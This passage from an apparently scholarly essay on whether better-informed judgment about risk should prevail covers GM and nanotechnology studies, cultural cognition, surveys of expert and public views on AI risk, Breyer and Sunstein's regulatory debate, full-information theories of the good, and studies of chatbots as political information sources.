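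The meetings were open to anyone, and people who already hated GM crops were especially likely to come. Independent evaluators led by Tom Horlick-Jones commissioned a representative survey shortly afterwards, in which 36 per cent of people opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and most of the rest had no firm view. The public was sceptical on balance, but far less hostile than the people who had filled in the feedback forms.

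The organisers had foreseen this, and recruited 77 people who were not involved in the issue to meet in small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members looked into the issue for themselves in between. According to the official report, they became more worried as they learned more, but also readier to accept some benefits, such as medical uses or help for poor countries. This part of the debate counts against the deficit model, but it was very small, and the evaluators criticised the materials, timetable and budget for the whole exercise.

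The Koreans and the British faced different questions, so the difference between their conclusions can't be explained only by the quality of their information. Korean panellists could see what they would lose by stopping, in money and in electricity, so in Margolis's terms both the danger and the benefit were on-screen. A British shopper gained nothing obvious from GM soya. The British had also recently lived through "mad cow" disease, when ministers told them that beef was safe and later had to retract it. Someone who spent two weeks reading about GM crops in 2003 would have learned about allergy tests, but also about matters other than deaths, such as who owned the seeds and how little anyone knew about long-term effects on wildlife.

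### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that information about a risk often moves different people in different directions. He attributed this to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. The idea comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who suggested in the early 1980s that people choose which dangers to worry about to suit the kind of society they want.

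Kahan and his colleagues measure people's values on two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measures whether people think rank and authority should decide who gets what. The second, from individualist to communitarian, measures whether people think individuals should look after themselves or society should look after them. Hierarchical individualists tend to admire industry and dislike restrictions on it, so they have a motive to doubt that a technology is dangerous. Egalitarian communitarians tend to blame industry for inequality, so they have a motive to believe that a technology is dangerous.

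In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on about 1,800 Americans. Nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, was a good subject because most people had barely heard of it. Half the participants said whether they expected its benefits to outweigh its risks. In each of two cultural groups, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, an estimated 61 per cent expected net benefits. The other half first read two short, balanced paragraphs about possible risks and benefits. Of these participants, an estimated 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians expected net benefits.

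Both groups had read the same paragraphs. Apparently each took from them whatever suited its general attitude to technology.

The participants in the experiment who got information about nanotechnology did not become more favourable to it as a group. Some observers had concluded that the public would come to like nanotechnology once it knew more, because polls had found that the few people who already knew about it tended to like it. Kahan and colleagues thought the more likely explanation for the polls was that people who like new technology in general had read about this one.

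### Does knowing more make the division wider?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, tested about 1,500 American adults on basic scientific knowledge and numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. People who scored higher disagreed with each other more, which suggests that the disagreement isn't simply a result of ignorance.

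Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be more worried, as climate scientists are. Concern rose a little with scores among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups differed most among their highest-scoring members. On nuclear power, people in both groups were less worried the higher they scored, but concern fell faster among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened there too.

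Kahan, Peters and colleagues later tried to show how this could happen. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), they gave participants results from a made-up trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of the people who used the cream improved (223 out of 298), against 84 per cent of those who didn't use it (107 out of 128), so the cream seems to make things worse. Most people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works, instead of comparing proportions. More numerate people were better at getting the correct answer. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. In that version, the numerate did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. One explanation is that people accept their first impression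 when they like it and otherwise do the arithmetic, which only the numerate can do.

This became one of the most cited findings in the field, but it hasn't held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) state their result in the title of their paper, *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. Numerate people may therefore be no more biased than the rest of us, though people may still be biased when they judge evidence.

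The broader pattern from 2012 has held on some topics but not on others. In *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found in US national survey data that better-educated people were more divided by politics or religion on stem cells, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change. There was little such division on GM food and nanotechnology at any level of education. So the split that reading two paragraphs produced in the 2009 experiment seems not to have appeared nationally, probably because political parties never fought over nanotechnology.

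The result also depends on what kind of knowledge researchers test. Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge as a Driver of Public Perceptions about Climate Change Reassessed*, surveyed people in six countries. People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, while those who knew more about its physical characteristics were equally or less concerned than others. A general science quiz, like the one in the 2012 study, may be a poor measure of how much someone knows about the issue in dispute.

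These findings are all correlational except those from the experiments on nanotechnology and the skin cream, and the strongest evidence of division is all from the United States. The Vermont committee and the ranking sessions suggest that small groups can converge quite well when they have good materials and no party line to defend. Cultural cognition is a better guide to what happens when people are given the facts during a political argument.

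### The public and the experts on AI

AI is a useful current case because the expert community is split. On some questions, though, experts are more favourable than the public, as they were about nuclear power. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed about 5,400 American adults and 1,000 experts. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

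The experts showed a familiar split between men and women, with 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expecting a positive effect. A little over half of both the expert and lay samples worried that the government would regulate too little.

Other experts sound much more alarmed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The specialists gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

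A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the second is a much lower bar. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these estimates that experts are calmer than the public. Saeri and colleagues asked about particular harms and Pew asked about the overall effect, so a person could consistently give both sets of answers. A study of AI risks also probably attracts people who think AI is risky.

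Members of the public also disagree with each other about AI risk. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed 5,255 responses from a national Pew survey and sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43 per cent, and "Extreme Alarm" made up another 29 per cent. People who were more worried about AI also saw speeding, drink-driving and other local traffic dangers as more serious. Rafe and colleagues read this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that risk beliefs express a general worldview. It might equally reflect a general tendency to worry, or a habit of choosing the more serious answer.

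### Researchers who hadn't heard the arguments

The calmer AI experts may be calm because they are the ones who lack information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

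Those who knew such ideas were more worried. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. This explanation applies the deficit model to machine-learning researchers instead of the public.

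This study has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. People who are worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, just as people who liked technology had a reason to read about nanotechnology. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −.23, so the two share about 5 per cent of their variation. Roughly one in ten of the people the researcher emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

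Field also ran an experiment, which tests the question more directly. Participants read one of four short passages: three were warnings about AI or technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Afterwards they were at most slightly more concerned, and he could not show that the readings had any effect. A few minutes of reading provides little information, and someone who had been thinking about neural networks for ten years would be right not to change their mind because of it.

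### An evening at Harvard

A longer session had a clearer effect on a different audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

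Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how likely 89 audience members thought future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 per cent before the event to 56.9 per cent after it. Most people (61 per cent) didn't change their answer, and 29 of the 35 who did raised their estimate.

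| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The 20 per cent of experts who went down were two people, so we can't conclude much from that row. The rest of the table suggests that the arguments mostly affected people who hadn't heard them before, as one would expect. After about an hour, the newcomers had also become much more confident in their answers.

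The audience was not typical of the public. About 180 people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the results include only half of them. Their answers started at about 50 per cent, whereas a 2023 survey of AI researchers had found a median of 5 per cent on a very similar question (without the clause about companies being unimpeded). Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker who clearly wanted them to. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, but Kestin was also the moderator and Soares the speaker.

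Whether the audience moved towards the experts depends on which experts are used for comparison. The audience's estimates started at ten times the median of the AI researchers of 2023 and moved further from it after the talk, but they moved closer to the views of Soares and people who agree with him. In Field's survey, people who knew the safety literature were more worried, but the audience did not show this pattern. Before the talk, how much people had heard made no clear difference to their estimates, and after it, those who had heard least beforehand were the most worried.

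Whether the audience left better informed depends on the subject. They had learned some arguments about how a superhuman system might behave, but presumably very little about how engineers train and test existing systems. That is also relevant, and the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about it than the others did. Nobody has spent an hour teaching the same audience about training and testing and then asked them the question again.

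## Should the better-informed judgment prevail?

Officials often have to act while experts and the public still disagree, so they need to decide whose judgment should count. American lawyers have argued about this since the late 1980s, mostly in connection with environmental rules. Philosophers had already been asking more generally whether what people would want with better information has authority over what they want now.

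### Thirty-one environmental problems

The EPA's comparison of expert and public worries, in which radon came near the top of the experts' list and at the bottom of the public's, grew out of an internal exercise. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems, considering cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems and effects on public welfare separately. The problems they thought worst were not always the ones that Congress and the agency were working hardest on. The agency's priorities matched the public's worries more closely than the staff's judgments did.

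In a follow-up report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), EPA's outside scientific advisers saw this as a sign of a problem. If an agency with a limited budget spends it on lesser problems, people face more danger than they need to. The advisers recommended that the agency focus on where it could reduce risk the most and improve the public's understanding of environmental risks.

The advisers' priorities differed from the public's, but more on some risks than on others. *Comparing perceptions of risk*, a textbook table, sets the advisers' priorities beside a US opinion poll from March 1990.

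| Problem | Americans who called it "very serious" | Priority for the EPA's advisers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | 66% | No |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 60% | Yes |
| Oil spills | 60% | No |
| Pesticides | 52% | Yes |
| Indoor air pollution | 22% | Yes |
| Radon | 17% | Yes |

People were not simply worrying about the wrong things, since most of them shared the experts' concern about the ozone layer and pesticides.

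The staff's rankings also can't show how the agency should have spent its money, because they covered only the risk that remained after existing controls. Suppose a type of waste would kill 500 people a year if nobody contained it, and strict rules have cut that to five. It would rank low because the rules work, and scrapping them would be a mistake. To set a budget, an agency needs to know how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent.

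### Five trillion dollars per life

The best-known case for giving experts more power is *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court the following year.

1. The public misjudges many risks, and Congress responds to public alarm with rigid laws.
2. Agencies with uncertain science and strict instructions then spend heavily on small risks, while larger ones get little attention.
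3. The same money could save many more lives elsewhere.
4. So a small group of experienced officials, with knowledge of several fields and some protection from politics, should set priorities across agencies.

The third step relied on a table, reprinted in *Reinventing the Regulatory State* (Pildes and Sunstein, 1995), of what various rules cost for each premature death they prevent. A ban on unvented space heaters cost $100,000 per death prevented, a ban on asbestos about $111 million, and a rule on waste from wood-preserving chemicals, at the bottom of the table, $5.7 trillion. The last figure is a ratio, and nobody spent trillions on the rule. A rule that costs $5.7 million and is expected to prevent a millionth of a death would produce the same figure.

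If the figures are taken at face value, the money that prevents one death through the asbestos ban could prevent more than a thousand at the heater ban's cost per death, but only if there were other rules left to make that saved lives as cheaply. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling later found that an earlier, widely copied table of this kind included many rules that had never taken effect. Some of its largest figures also came from discounting, which counts a death decades from now as much less than a death today. So even the experts' numbers contained judgments about what matters, though that doesn't make the whole table worthless.

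Breyer's proposal came up at his confirmation hearing in 1994. Joe Biden, then a senator, told him that Americans know coal dust kills more people than reactors do and fear reactors more anyway. Biden thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that they would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis. He was predicting that the public would resemble Ben, who weighs unfairness, rather than Carla, who has the death toll wrong. He offered no evidence for this, though he may have been right about some people.

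### Sunstein's two positions

Sunstein mostly agreed with Breyer in 2001. He thought ordinary people make frequent and predictable mistakes about risk, and that these mistakes lead to deaths when governments act on them. In his view, democracies should respond to people's values but not to their errors, so officials should usually follow the evidence even when the public disagrees.

He made two exceptions. Some deaths are especially bad and deserve extra attention. And a regulator that relies on statistics alone will lose the public trust it needs to do its job. Slovic had shown how hard trust is to regain. In one of his studies, people judged 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear plant. An accident in another state would badly damage their trust, while a year without safety problems would do little to build it. Slovic concluded that governments should share power with the public, but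 Sunstein worried that wider participation could simply spread the fear.

Six years earlier he sounded much more sympathetic to the public. In the 1995 article, he and Richard Pildes, another law professor, argued that lay views could be "richer and more rational than the expert alternatives". They asked why a sensible person would look only at the number of deaths. In one of their examples, the same exposure to a chemical is more acceptable to research scientists, who chose the work and find it rewarding, than to the laboratory assistants who clean up afterwards. It would be odd to call the assistants irrational for objecting more strongly.

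They did not think that officials should always defer to the public, however. What officials should do depends on why the two sides disagree.

| Why the public and the experts disagree | What Pildes and Sunstein recommend |
|---|---|
| The public has made a factual mistake | Don't defer to it. Explain the mistake, and if an accident has just caused alarm, wait for it to pass |
| The two sides have different values | Don't defer to the experts. Let people deliberate, with experts taking part, and respect the result |
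| Nobody can tell which | Involve the public, in order to find out people's reasons |

The last row covers many cases, including the extra weight that people give to disasters. That weight might come from the trouble everyone has with small probabilities, but it might also reflect harm beyond the deaths themselves. After a dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing about 120 people and leaving 4,000 homeless, researchers found the survivors still listless and cut off from one another nearly two years later. If a disaster also destroys a community, four times as many deaths could be much more than four times as bad.

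Sunstein held in 1995 that officials should ignore mistakes and respect values, and his principle was almost the same in 2001. But by then he thought mistakes explained more of the gap. His change of mind was therefore largely about a question of fact, which the psychometric ratings can't settle because Ben and Carla give the same answers.

### Polluters and people who don't exercise

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette attacked Sunstein's later position in her review of his book *Risk and Reason* (2002) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She thought that philosophers who rejected cost-benefit analysis outright were wrong, but she objected that Sunstein treated it as enough to settle a decision, when it is only one of the things a decision needs.

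One of her examples comes from the book, where Sunstein compared industrial toxins, which he said killed 60,000 Americans a year, with poor diet and lack of exercise. He thought it irrational for the public to demand spending on toxins but not on diet and exercise. Shrader-Frechette replied that people have a right to decide how much to exercise, but a company has no right to put its waste into other people's air just because inactivity kills more of them. If she is right, someone who knew both death tolls exactly could still give priority to the toxins. She added that people may reject an official estimate because they don't trust its source, or because nobody will compensate them. She said the legal limit on liability for a nuclear accident excluded 98 per cent of worst-case losses.

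She also doubted that the experts knew enough to deserve deference. She said that risk estimates are typically wrong by a factor of between 10,000 and a million when there are no accident records. For the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, she cited an international review that found far larger uncertainty in the predicted radiation doses. These are sweeping claims. Uncertainty of that size means that an official can't dismiss the public's fears as mistaken by pointing to a single best estimate, though it doesn't show that the fears were accurate either. The argument is much weaker for cars or swimming, where there are records of deaths.

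Shrader-Frechette and Sunstein disagreed less than the tone of her review suggests. He had portrayed her as wanting ordinary people, not experts, to resolve disputes about risk, but she objected that her book had asked for both expert analysis and public deliberation.

### Values or blunders?

Sunstein's distinction assumes that people's values can be separated from their mistakes. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues), which circulated in 2005 and appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, raised a more fundamental challenge by arguing that cultural cognition ties the two together.

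1. People tend to believe whatever facts about a risk fit their idea of a good society.
2. A fear that seems to be about deaths may therefore also express, for example, an objection to the power of large companies.
3. If officials throw out the fear because the death toll is wrong, they throw out the objection as well.
4. So cost-benefit analysis by experts removes more than errors. It also cuts the law off from what people want their society to be like.

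Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, accepted much of the first step and drew the opposite conclusion.

1. Cultural differences over risk come largely from two ordinary mechanisms. People believe what those around them seem to believe, and they let their moral and political commitments influence their judgments of fact.
2. Both mechanisms are part of "bounded rationality", the limits on how well people can think.
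3. A false belief is still false if somebody's values produced it.
4. So a democracy should respond to the values but need not act on the belief.

Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape experts' risk judgments too. They also argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as products of bounded rationality.

Sunstein would still disagree with Kahan and Slovic about someone like Dora, an imaginary neighbour of Ben and Carla. She distrusts large companies, so she believes the chemical plant kills 140 people a year when it kills 40. Sunstein would treat her like Carla and correct the number. Kahan and Slovic would say she is more like Ben, because her answer expresses something she cares about. She is a bit like both. It would be wrong to regulate the plant as if 140 people were dying, but also wrong to conclude that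 Dora has no complaint once the number is right.

An official could tell Dora the true figure and ask her again. If she still objects and gives a reason that doesn't depend on the deaths, that reason should count. But the experiments on cultural cognition suggest that people like Dora are the most likely to reject the new figure, so this test may not work on the people for whom officials need it most.

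Failing that, the government could use the figure of 40 when it sets the plant's safety rules, and let Dora argue about corporate power in elections or debates on tax and ownership. Sunstein's principle more or less implies this, and it seems the better policy on the whole. But it works only if somebody there will listen. If an office that counts deaths makes the decision and nobody else reviews it, the criticism from Kahan and colleagues is correct.

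They also offered a defence of Sunstein's programme that he hadn't made. When a safety rule openly endorses one group's vision of society, the other groups lose the policy dispute and also hear from the state that their way of life is inferior. An argument about expected deaths is duller and less divisive. So they saw a danger in letting worldviews decide the law directly, but they did not think handing decisions to experts was the only way to avoid it.

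Both sides agreed that values influence what people believe about risks, that some of the resulting beliefs are wrong, and that a democracy has to take people's values seriously. They disagreed about whether values can legitimately influence policy through mistaken beliefs.

### Taking turns

Ten years before that exchange, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had proposed a compromise in its report *Understanding Risk* (1996). The report dealt with a common way of making decisions, in which scientists estimate the risk and officials then explain the estimate to the public. By then it is too late for anyone to point out that the scientists have studied the wrong thing.

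The report recommended alternating analysis and deliberation. It used "analysis" to mean systematic methods that specialists can check, such as measurement and modelling, and "deliberation" to mean discussion among everyone with a stake in the decision, including the scientists. For a smelter that emits arsenic, the process might go as follows.

1. Residents, workers, officials and scientists discuss what they are worried about. Residents ask about vegetables from their gardens as well as the air, and workers ask about their jobs.
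2. Scientists measure the arsenic in the vegetables and the air, and economists estimate how many jobs would go under different limits.
3. Everyone discusses the results. Someone notices that the estimates assume adults, and asks about children.
4. The scientists redo that part, and the group compares the options again.
5. The agency decides and explains its reasons.

The EPA had tried something similar in 1983, before it set limits for a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington. According to Pildes and Sunstein, the results of its three public workshops were mixed. Some residents complained that the question was too technical for them, but officials learned about concerns that weren't technical. A survey of people who had attended public hearings found that their knowledge of the risks made little difference to how much risk they would tolerate.

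Oregon went further when it decided which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. More than 1,000 people discussed their values at 47 community meetings, residents rated the effects of various conditions on their quality of life in a telephone survey, and 54 panels of health professionals estimated how well treatments worked. A commission used all this to rank 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature funded the first 587. Doctors knew more than the public about whether a treatment would work, but that gave them no special authority on whether preventing a death should come before relieving chronic pain. A weakness was that many people at the meetings worked in health care and few were on Medicaid.

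Sunstein's principle requires knowing whether a disagreement concerns facts or values, and the Research Council's approach makes this easier to find out than his preferred institutions would. But the approach includes no rule for whose judgment should prevail if people still disagree after several rounds of deliberation. The Council accepted that deliberation would not always produce agreement and left the final decision to the responsible officials.

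### Mill's judges

The argument so far has been based only on the assumption that better-informed people have authority over facts. Some philosophers think they have authority over values too.

John Stuart Mill claimed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just greater in amount. To compare two pleasures, he said, we should ask people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer poetry to a simple game, even when poetry brings more discontent, then poetry is the higher pleasure. Where these "competent judges" disagree, the majority decides.

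Mill's standard is stricter than it sounds, because a judge must have experience of both things being compared. A toxicologist knows far more than the neighbours about what a chemical does to the liver, but may not know what it is like to live beside the plant and have no say in it. Neither the toxicologist nor the neighbours would qualify to judge a question that involves both the chemical's effects and the experience of living there.

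Deciding who is competent to judge is also a familiar problem. Mill knew that people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures sometimes give them up for the lower ones, and he said this was because they had lost the capacity for the higher. That may be true of some of them. But if we disqualify everyone who rejects a conclusion, agreement among the remaining judges isn't evidence for it.

### From Brandt to Railton

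Richard Brandt developed the idea into a test that individuals could in principle apply to themselves. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with all the relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at the right moments, without persuasion by a therapist. Someone terrified of flying would think about the accident statistics again and again, including when about to board. Brandt's definition would count the fear as irrational if it faded and rational if it survived, even if it survived only because of a horrible childhood experience.

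Peter Railton's 1986 version replaced the informed self with an informed adviser. He held that what is good for a person is what an idealized version of that person, with full knowledge of their situation and character and no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In his example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

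Making Lonnie-Plus an adviser solves a problem. With full information, Lonnie wouldn't want a guidebook for himself, because he would already know everything in it. But the actual Lonnie could use one, so Lonnie-Plus, who wants things on Lonnie's behalf, would tell him to buy one.

Such theories, called full-information accounts, hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. They fit cases like Lonnie's very well, and Carla's too. Carla cares only about deaths, so a Carla-Plus who knew the true toll would want her to stop treating the plant as the worse hazard.

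### Would the adviser still be you?

The first objection is to the word "vivid" in Brandt's test. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same fact can be represented in different ways, which can move people differently. Suppose (the figures are invented) that asbestos in a city's schools gives each of 300,000 pupils a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. Officials could say that each child is 99.999 per cent safe, or that about three children will get cancer, or they could show a film about one of the three. A parent might want the asbestos left alone after hearing the first statement but removed after seeing the film. Brandt's test therefore gives no definite answer until somebody chooses a representation, and the facts don't determine which one to choose.

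David Sobel's 1994 objection is that an adviser would have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly. But part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community, which rejects much of modern life, is not knowing the alternatives well. Someone who has already lived as a New York banker can't have that experience. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but it is unclear why those memories should add up to one reliable point of view. Sobel also suggested that an adviser who had known much better lives might see ours the way we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

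Connie Rosati (1995) argued that acquiring so much knowledge would change a person's character. Appreciating a life of solitary scholarship or of constant danger may require a particular temperament, and nobody can have every temperament at once. The adviser who had acquired all this knowledge might share little with the original person except a name. The original person could fairly ask why this stranger's preferences should decide what is good for her.

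Railton's defenders can reply that the adviser is supposed to want what is good for the original person *as she is*, much as a good doctor prescribes what suits the patient rather than the doctor. This helps with Sobel's gloomy adviser but doesn't fully answer Rosati, since an adviser with a different character may still misjudge what suits the original person.

All these objections are much stronger against full information than against a little more information. Nobody becomes a different person by learning that milk is bad for dehydration, and Carla doesn't become one by reading the death toll. Ten years in the chemical industry might change someone, and the industry toxicologists who saw chemicals as more benign may or may not have changed in a way that made them better judges. When a better-informed group disagrees with everyone else, we should therefore ask whether its members learned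 a few relevant facts or had experiences that changed what they care about.

Even a perfect full-information account would not show that informed people should get their way. Such an account concerns what is good for one person, so what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, wants for Lonnie gives him no authority over Lonnie's fellow travellers. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". One can accept that someone is right and still question their authority.

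### Estimating what voters would want

Political scientists have tried to calculate what the public would want if it knew more. They usually compare informed and uninformed people who are otherwise alike. Asking only well-informed people would be simpler, but they tend to be richer, older and better educated than average, so their views partly reflect their own interests.

In a hypothetical population, 70 per cent of people are poor and 30 per cent are rich, and the question is whether they support free trade.

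| | Share who are informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rich | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Actual support is 44 per cent among the poor (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60) and 62 per cent among the rich, which makes about 49 per cent overall. To estimate informed opinion, the researcher gives every poor person the views of the informed poor, gives every rich person the views of the informed rich, and keeps the population 70 per cent poor:

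0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63 per cent

A narrow minority has become a clear majority. Real studies do the same thing by regression, with many more characteristics than income.

Larry Bartels (1996) applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He found that the errors of uninformed voters cancelled out only in part, contrary to the hopes of some theorists. He estimated that full information would change an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about 10 percentage points on average, and the result for the whole electorate by about three. By his estimate, sitting presidents did nearly five points better than they would have with informed voters.

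Scott Althaus extended the method to policy opinions, using factual quizzes to measure knowledge. The estimated changes were modest on most questions but large enough on some to reverse the majority. Informed opinion was, for instance, more favourable to abortion rights and less favourable to government intervention in the economy.

Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) comes closest to the risk studies because it compares ordinary Americans with economists. Caplan estimated what the public would believe if people had an economist's training but kept their income, job security, politics and other characteristics. Those characteristics explained only about a fifth of the gap between the two groups' beliefs. He attributed the rest to the economists' knowledge and concluded that the public was mostly wrong.

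Rowe and Wright had criticized studies of risk for not matching experts and lay people on such characteristics, so Caplan's adjustment is an improvement. But it can only remove the effects of characteristics that somebody measured. People who follow politics closely may also be more trusting of official sources, or more interested in argument for its own sake. Students who already like markets may be more likely to study economics.

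In the invented example, informed people were 20 points more favourable to trade than uninformed people with the same income. If only half of that difference came from knowledge, informing everyone would bring support to about 56 per cent. If none of it did, support would stay at 49 per cent and free trade would lose. The survey data would be the same whether all, half or none of the difference came from knowledge.

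An experiment avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the information. Martin Gilens (2001) told a randomly chosen part of a national sample that foreign aid was less than 1 per cent of the federal budget, and those people were less likely to want it cut. The effect was greatest among people who already knew a lot about politics. This is better evidence than the regressions that knowledge itself changes opinions, but it concerns a single fact. If Gilens had instead told them how much aid goes missing, they would also have been better informed, but they might have wanted to cut more of it.

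## What else changes when the information comes from an AI adviser?

Gilens gave people one fact about foreign aid and changed nothing else. The AI advisers in the first assembly would talk with its members for three weekends, so they could affect what members believe, which considerations they notice, how much weight they give each one, and how they frame the question.

Ben rates the chemical plant at 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 (the figures are again invented), and an adviser could change that rating in several ways.

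| What the adviser changes | What Ben now thinks | His new rating |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | New filters have cut the deaths from 40 to 10 | 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 |
| A consideration | There is a school next door, which scores 4 for danger to children, with a weight of 10 | 140 + 10 × 4 = 180 |
| A weight | Unfairness deserves a weight of 5, not 20 | 40 + 5 × 5 = 65 |
| The question | "Should the town close the plant?" matters more than "How risky is it?" | Still 140, but he may vote to keep the plant for its jobs |

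Changing the weight lowers the plant's rating to well below mountaineering's 100, even though Ben has learned nothing new about the plant. The lower rating alone wouldn't show why he had become less worried.

To separate the effect of information from other kinds of influence, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same facts without the AI, but very few experiments have one.

### One voter guide, two ways to read it

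The cleanest comparison comes from *BallotBot*, for which Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. They assigned each voter to a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half got the official voter guide to that measure as a web page, and the other half got a chatbot that answered questions from the same guide.

The chatbot group answered questions that required reading further into the guide with 18 per cent higher accuracy and in 10 per cent less time, but did no better on basic questions. They were about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. The two groups scored the same a week later in a quiz without either tool.

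The chatbot, which had only the guide's facts and arguments to work with, helped people find that information and had no clear effect on which way they voted. The estimate was imprecise, so there could have been a moderate shift, but this is still the most reassuring evidence available.

Most chatbots can draw on much more than one guide. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 British adults research two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. Doing research had an estimated effect of .26 in the units of their statistical model, and using the chatbot instead of the search engine changed that effect by only .02.

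People's political opinions also became more progressive, again by nearly the same amount in both groups. Without the search group, a reader could have attributed the shift to the chatbot. In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed the chatbot either to persuade users or to agree with their existing views, and neither instruction made a detectable difference. The sessions were short and the models date from 2024, so current systems might do worse or better.

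In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in the United States on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help. They did not learn substantially more than Google users, but they understood what they had found somewhat better.

### Conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from people who hold them firmly. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI system then argued against those reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not significantly recovered two months later.

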